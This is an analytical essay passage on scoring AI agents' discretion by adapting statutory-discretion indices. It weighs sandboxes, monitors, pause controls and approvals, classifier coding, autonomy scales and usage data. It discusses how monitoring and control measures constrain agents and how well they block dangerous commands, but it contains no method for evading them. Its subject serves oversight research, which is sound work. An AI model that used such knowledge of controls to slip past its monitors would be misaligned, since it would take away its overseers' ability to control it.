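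So t has to reflect how strong the controls are, not only whether they exist. If the four together are half as strong as they could be, t is 0.5 and d is 0.193. It is difficult to decide what "half as strong" means.

One candidate for a new category is the share of harmful actions that the controls stop in a test. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. A coder who records only whether a control exists would score the two the same, because both review a command before it runs. With these figures as values of t, the purchasing agent's d is 0.333 with the human testers and 0.042 with the automated check.

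That ranks the two arrangements sensibly by safety, but 0.042 is hard to believe as a measure of discretion. Discretion covers good decisions as well as bad ones, and a check that stops nearly every dangerous command but allows ordinary ones still leaves the agent free to choose the supplier, the price and the quantity.

Another candidate is the share of the agent's options, harmful or not, that the controls remove. A ban on orders from new suppliers would score high on this measure but wouldn't prevent overpayments to existing suppliers. A principal would probably want both figures, and a single t can't represent both.

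The formula also assumes that technical controls and procedures don't overlap. If a written rule caps spending at $1,000 and the agent's account holds only $1,000, the account makes the rule more reliable but removes no further options. The formula still subtracts for both. Technical controls can also overlap with each other, as two monitors with correlated errors do.

### Equal weights

Giving every category the same weight seems even odder once the list includes both a weekly report and a sandbox. Epstein and O'Halloran defended equal weights with a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding an unseen quantity, or factor, that could explain why several measurements rise and fall together. They measured whether each category was present, and the factor might be something like Congress's wish to keep an agency under control. A category's loading is its correlation with the factor.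 If all the categories have similar loadings on one factor, counting the categories is a reasonable way to estimate it.

The loadings averaged 0.39. With a single factor, the square of a category's loading is the share of its variation that the factor explains, so the factor explains about 15% of the variation in a category with the average loading. The unexplained share, called the uniqueness, ranged from 0.70 to 0.93, which means the factor explained between 7% and 30% of the variation in each category. Whether a law provides for public hearings, for example, depends mostly on things other than the common factor.

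In fairness to the index, many weak signals can add up to a decent one. If fourteen categories each have a loading of 0.39, the share of the variation in their total that comes from the common factor is

(14 × 0.39)² ÷ [(14 × 0.39)² + 14 × (1 − 0.39²)] ≈ 0.72

which many researchers would accept. The calculation takes for granted that there is only one factor, however, and the evidence on that is worse.

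Epstein and O'Halloran report a statistically significant result from a test of one factor against more. A one-factor model has to reproduce the 91 correlations between pairs of the fourteen categories from only fourteen loadings. The test checks whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. Statisticians usually take a significant result as evidence that one factor is not enough. That evidence may be weak here, because the standard test assumes measurements that follow a bell curve, which yes-or-no data do not, and so it can reject a model too readily. Even so, the result does not support adding up all fourteen categories with equal weights.

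Franchino and colleagues agree that some constraints restrict an executive more than others, but warn that weighting them accordingly is difficult in practice.

Equal weights would need a new justification for AI agents, because one control may replace another. The laws that delegated more tended to carry more constraints of every kind. But a firm may buy a good sandbox so that it can drop approvals, and Anthropic's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. If sandboxes and approvals are negatively correlated across deployments, they would load on a common factor with opposite signs. A count would then give the same f to an agent with a strict sandbox and no approvals as to one with approvals and no sandbox.

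### Counting uses instead of kinds

Franchino and colleagues distinguish between counting the kinds of constraint and counting how often constraints are used, and this distinction applies to new categories as much as to old ones. For constraints on the European Commission, the correlation between the two counts fell from 0.83 in a dataset of laws from 1958 to 1993 to 0.57 in one covering 1985 to 2016.

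The most extreme case is Directive 2013/36, a European banking supervision law with 551 provisions. It contains seven of the twelve kinds of constraint on the European list, a ratio of 0.58, which is the highest in the dataset. But it uses them only 22 times, or 0.04 times per provision, which is below average. Long laws tend to accumulate kinds of constraint simply because they are long, and an AI agent with two hundred permissions would probably accumulate them for the same reason.

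Counting categories also gives a coarse measure. With twelve categories, the ratio can take only thirteen values, and one coding mistake changes it by about 0.08. With eighteen, one mistake would change it by about 0.056, which is a slight reason to prefer a longer list.

Counting uses would show how many actions a technical control covers. A sandbox that confines eight of the purchasing agent's actions would count eight times, and one that confines a single action would count once. But when controls overlap, as they usually do on AI agents, the uses can outnumber the permissions. Suppose each of the five original constraints applies to one permission, and the monitor and the pause each cover all twelve outside actions. The total is 29 uses over 20 permissions, a ratio of 1.45, and d is minus 0.27, although Epstein and O'Halloran built their formula to avoid negative discretion. A coder could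 instead record the share of permissions with at least one constraint, but that would treat an action under three controls the same as an action under one.

Computers might do the counting, though their record on European laws suggests caution. In 2020 Jason Anastasopoulos and Anthony Bertelli trained sixteen classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on provisions that Franchino had coded by hand. Franchino and colleagues judge that five perform well, three are middling and eight are poor. Their bar for acceptable performance was low. It was a score above 0.5 on F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged provisions that truly belong, with recall, the share of true cases that the program finds:

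F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The classifier for public hearings found every real case, and about seven in ten of its flags were right, for an F1 of roughly 0.82. Laws describe hearings in consistent language that appears nowhere else. The classifiers did badly on categories with similar wording, such as powers another body may exercise over a decision and approvals a decision must have.

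New categories for AI agents would contain many pairs of controls that are easy to confuse. A product's documentation may describe a monitor that reports and a monitor that blocks in almost the same way. It may also blur the difference between a purchase that waits for approval and one that goes ahead unless someone cancels it. Nobody has yet coded a large set of examples for a program to learn from. Modern language models can work from a written definition, so they may need fewer examples than the classifiers of 2020 did, but someone would still have to check their answers against careful human coding.

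### Stretching a category or starting a new one

A coder who applies the categories loosely can file the monitor under direct oversight and avoid most of this work, but that makes the category vaguer, a problem the political scientist Giovanni Sartori described in 1970. Scholars had begun to compare countries all over the world, and they were making old terms fit new cases by letting the meanings become vague, which Sartori called conceptual stretching. He recommended that anyone who wants a term to cover more cases openly remove one of its defining properties and apply the reduced definition to every case, old and new.

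To make the monitor clearly count as direct oversight, a coder might drop the requirement that the reviewer be an outsider and include any review of the delegate's work by someone or something else. Ordinary supervisors would then count too, and the old laws would need to be rescored. The coders found direct oversight in 7% of those laws, but nearly every agency has supervisors, so almost all the laws would now earn the point and the category might become useless for distinguishing between them.

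A new category for AI monitoring leaves the old definitions intact but lengthens the list of categories. It will be empty for every agency in the sample, so it helps to compare AI agents with one another but not with agencies.

Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001) separate the background concept, which takes in everything people mean by a word, from the systematised concept, the particular meaning a researcher adopts. The researcher then chooses indicators for that meaning and uses them to score cases. Epstein and O'Halloran adopted a narrow meaning of discretion, the freedom that the text of a law leaves an agency. Adding four categories changes the indicator for that concept, while testing which actions the agent can complete changes the concept itself. More careful coding therefore won't settle whether the purchasing agent's true score is 0.386 or 0.042, because that disagreement is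 mostly about what to measure.

Adcock and Collier also describe ways to check an indicator. One is to ask whether it covers the whole concept and nothing else, and eighteen categories clearly improve on fourteen in this respect. Another is to compare its scores with other measures of the same concept, and a third is to test whether the scores behave as accepted theory predicts. The American index passed a test of the third kind when laws scored lower under divided government. Adcock and Collier caution that an indicator valid in one setting may fail in another. Reporting requirements, for example, may constrain officials more than AI agents, because a report to a hostile congressional committee can end an official's career, while an AI agent's weekly report may go unread.

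### How researchers measure the autonomy of AI agents

Most recent measures of AI agents start from autonomy rather than statutes. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, without running them. They rated each application as low, middle or high on five attributes. Two concern the agent's possible impact (the actions it can take and the environment it works in), and three concern oversight (how its parts interact, whether it consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing).

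They classify container isolation under "environment", which falls under "impact". This is consistent with treating a sandbox as a way to reduce what the principal delegates rather than as another procedure.

Their work also gives a rough idea of which new categories coders could apply consistently. Three raters scored every application, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

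| Attribute | Agreement among raters | Nearest part of the enlarged index |
|---|---|---|
| How the parts interact | 0.67 | None |
| Whether the agent consults a person | 0.65 | Sign-off and pausing |
| Environment | 0.60 | Sandboxing |
| Whether anyone can see what it does | 0.47 | Monitoring |
| Actions | 0.30 | The delegation ratio, r |

Raters could often read human involvement from the code, because AutoGen has a setting for it: never, always, or only when the agent is about to finish. Visibility was harder to rate, since logs that help a developer may be useless to the user. The low figure for actions is a problem for the index with or without the new categories, because r depends on what the agents can do, and raters disagreed about that because developers add their own tools. However, ten applications are a small sample, and three levels are cruder than a count of permissions.

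The Knight First Amendment Institute's five-level scale, by Kevin Feng and two colleagues, classifies agents by the user's role instead. The user is an operator at level 1, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at level 5, an observer. The purchasing agent, which needs approval only for large orders, would be at level 4, and adding all four technical controls would not change that. Even at level 5 the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch, and the framework treats the agent's environment separately. The scale is useful for describing how people work with an agent, but it hardly reflects the controls that the statutory list also omits.

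Feng and colleagues propose to find an agent's autonomy level by testing it with a person on standby. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the person gives it approvals, then advice, then more active help, until it succeeds. The level depends on how much help it needed. But the test would give the same level to two agents that needed the same help, even if one needed it because its designers made it ask and the other because it isn't very capable. That is hard to reconcile with their argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability.

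The same level number can mean different things on different scales. In the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects, level 3 can mean that the AI is a collaborator or that the user is a consultant, so a firm that advertises a "level 3 agent" tells its customers very little.

Some schemes, such as the one in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), define an agent's autonomy separately from its permission to take part in an action. The discretion index combines the two. At level A2 in that paper, an agent may act only after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms the action. At A3 it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents. The purchasing agent would be at A3 for small orders and A2 for large ones, and recording both levels is more informative than averaging them.

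Keeping the scores separate also helps a firm decide how rigorous an agent's controls should be. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. Using d for this purpose would be circular, because d already subtracts the controls. An agent with many controls would score low and appear to need few.

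In Anthropic's study of how agents are used in practice, Claude rated 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Combining the two scores would hide that the most autonomous agents were often doing the least risky work.

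In the study, newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The same software therefore needs a different d for different users, and a product's settings alone can't determine it. Anthropic treats the study's ratings as comparative, so an 8 means more than a 4 but not twice as much. The company also can't see whether a customer reviews an agent's work later. The study found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, but this again counts only whether a safeguard seemed to be present.

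Usage data also describe only what an agent did, which can be much less than it could have done. If the purchasing agent has never placed a $50,000 order, the records don't show whether something would have stopped it or nobody needed an order that large.

### Choosing among the four measures

| Measure | Result for the purchasing agent | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch the old categories | 0.300 with a monitor and a pause | One scale for agencies and AI agents | The categories lose their meaning, or the old laws need rescoring |
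| Add four new categories | 0.433 with none of them, 0.300 with all | The missing controls become visible | The score depends on the length of the list |
| Report two scores | 0.386, with the technical controls reported beside it | Published scores for laws remain comparable | Readers must weigh the two themselves |
| Test what the agent can do | Unknown until somebody runs the test | Captures strength and breadth | Expensive, and soon out of date |

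Stretching is the weakest choice. It saves effort by blurring categories that took their makers some trouble to define.

Adding categories works for a study of AI agents alone, provided the researchers fix the list before they see the scores. For comparing agents with agencies, two scores seem better than a single index because they would be harder to misread, though less tidy. The first would be d on the original fourteen categories. The second would set out what each technical control covers and how well it performed in tests, without multiplying everything into one number.

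A firm deciding whether to let an agent pay its bills needs the test more than any of the indices. Testers could have the agent attempt each of its twelve outside actions ten times, using test accounts and varying the amounts and suppliers. They would count how many of the 120 attempts took effect without anyone else's decision. If 42 did, the share would be 0.35. The test would distinguish between two agents that a coder scores alike, one with a spending cap in its written instructions and one whose bank refuses payments above the cap. It would cover only the attempts the testers thought of, and they would have to repeat it whenever someone changed the model, the tools or the settings.

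### Data that would test a new category

A category is useful only if some agents have the control and others don't. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty widely used agents, is probably the best public source for checking this. It found a documented way to pause or stop twenty of the agents and documented sandboxing or similar isolation for nine, so both controls vary enough to be worth recording. However, the figures describe products at the end of 2025, and the researchers read documentation and tried some demonstrations but did not test whether the controls worked.

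They also distinguished two findings that the discretion index merges. "None" meant they had confirmed that a control was absent, and "None found" meant they had found no public information. Of their 1,350 entries, 227 had no information, as did more than half of the entries on safety. A coder who counts a control as absent whenever information is missing will overstate the discretion of agents whose makers publish little. Reporting the score as a range would be more accurate. If the purchasing agent had its five original constraints, one documented technical control and three that nobody could confirm, its score on the list of eighteen would lie between 0.30 and 0.40.

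Silence is a problem for the American index too. Lowande and Shipan (2021), in *Where Is Presidential Power?*, point out that the *Congressional Quarterly* summaries have become shorter over time while laws have become longer. A constraint could therefore disappear from the data because an editor left it out of the summary.

Thirty agents are also too few to show whether the new controls belong with the old ones. Eighteen categories form 153 pairs, and a sample of thirty would estimate most of their correlations badly. Several hundred deployments, each coded by two people working separately, would be enough for a factor analysis, which could show whether sandboxes and approvals occur together or replace each other. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, but these all come from one product, so they can't show how controls vary between vendors.

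Expert judgement could serve as an independent check on the scores. To measure presidential power, Lowande and Shipan gave each of their experts twenty pairs of policy areas and asked in which one the President had more discretion. Choosing between two is easier than rating one on a scale, and a statistical model turns the choices into scores for all fifty-four areas, with a margin of error. In a common version of such a model, if two items have scores a and b, the chance that an expert picks the first is

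eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

so a gap of 1 between the scores means that about 73% of experts would pick the higher. Their results fitted the long-standing view that presidents have more discretion in foreign affairs than at home.

Researchers could show people who run AI agents the full settings of two deployments and ask which agent has more room to decide. If the new categories are useful, the enlarged index should match those choices more often than the old one does. A good test pair would be the agent with five rules in its instructions, which a strict coder scores at 0.386, and the agent with no rules but a monitor that can stop it immediately, which scores 0.6. The people surveyed might all overestimate how well monitors work, so their agreement would not prove that the control works.

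An experiment would come closer to proving that a control limits an agent's discretion. Researchers could give the same agent similar tasks, switch on one control for a random half of them, and record how many of the agent's actions took effect without anyone else's decision. If they judged one action per task, they would need about 360 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% at the 5% significance level. A control that made no difference in such an experiment would not deserve a point for limiting discretion, but it might still deserve one for something else. For example, a monitor that only writes reports doesn't change the agent's choices, but it lets the principal find out what they were.
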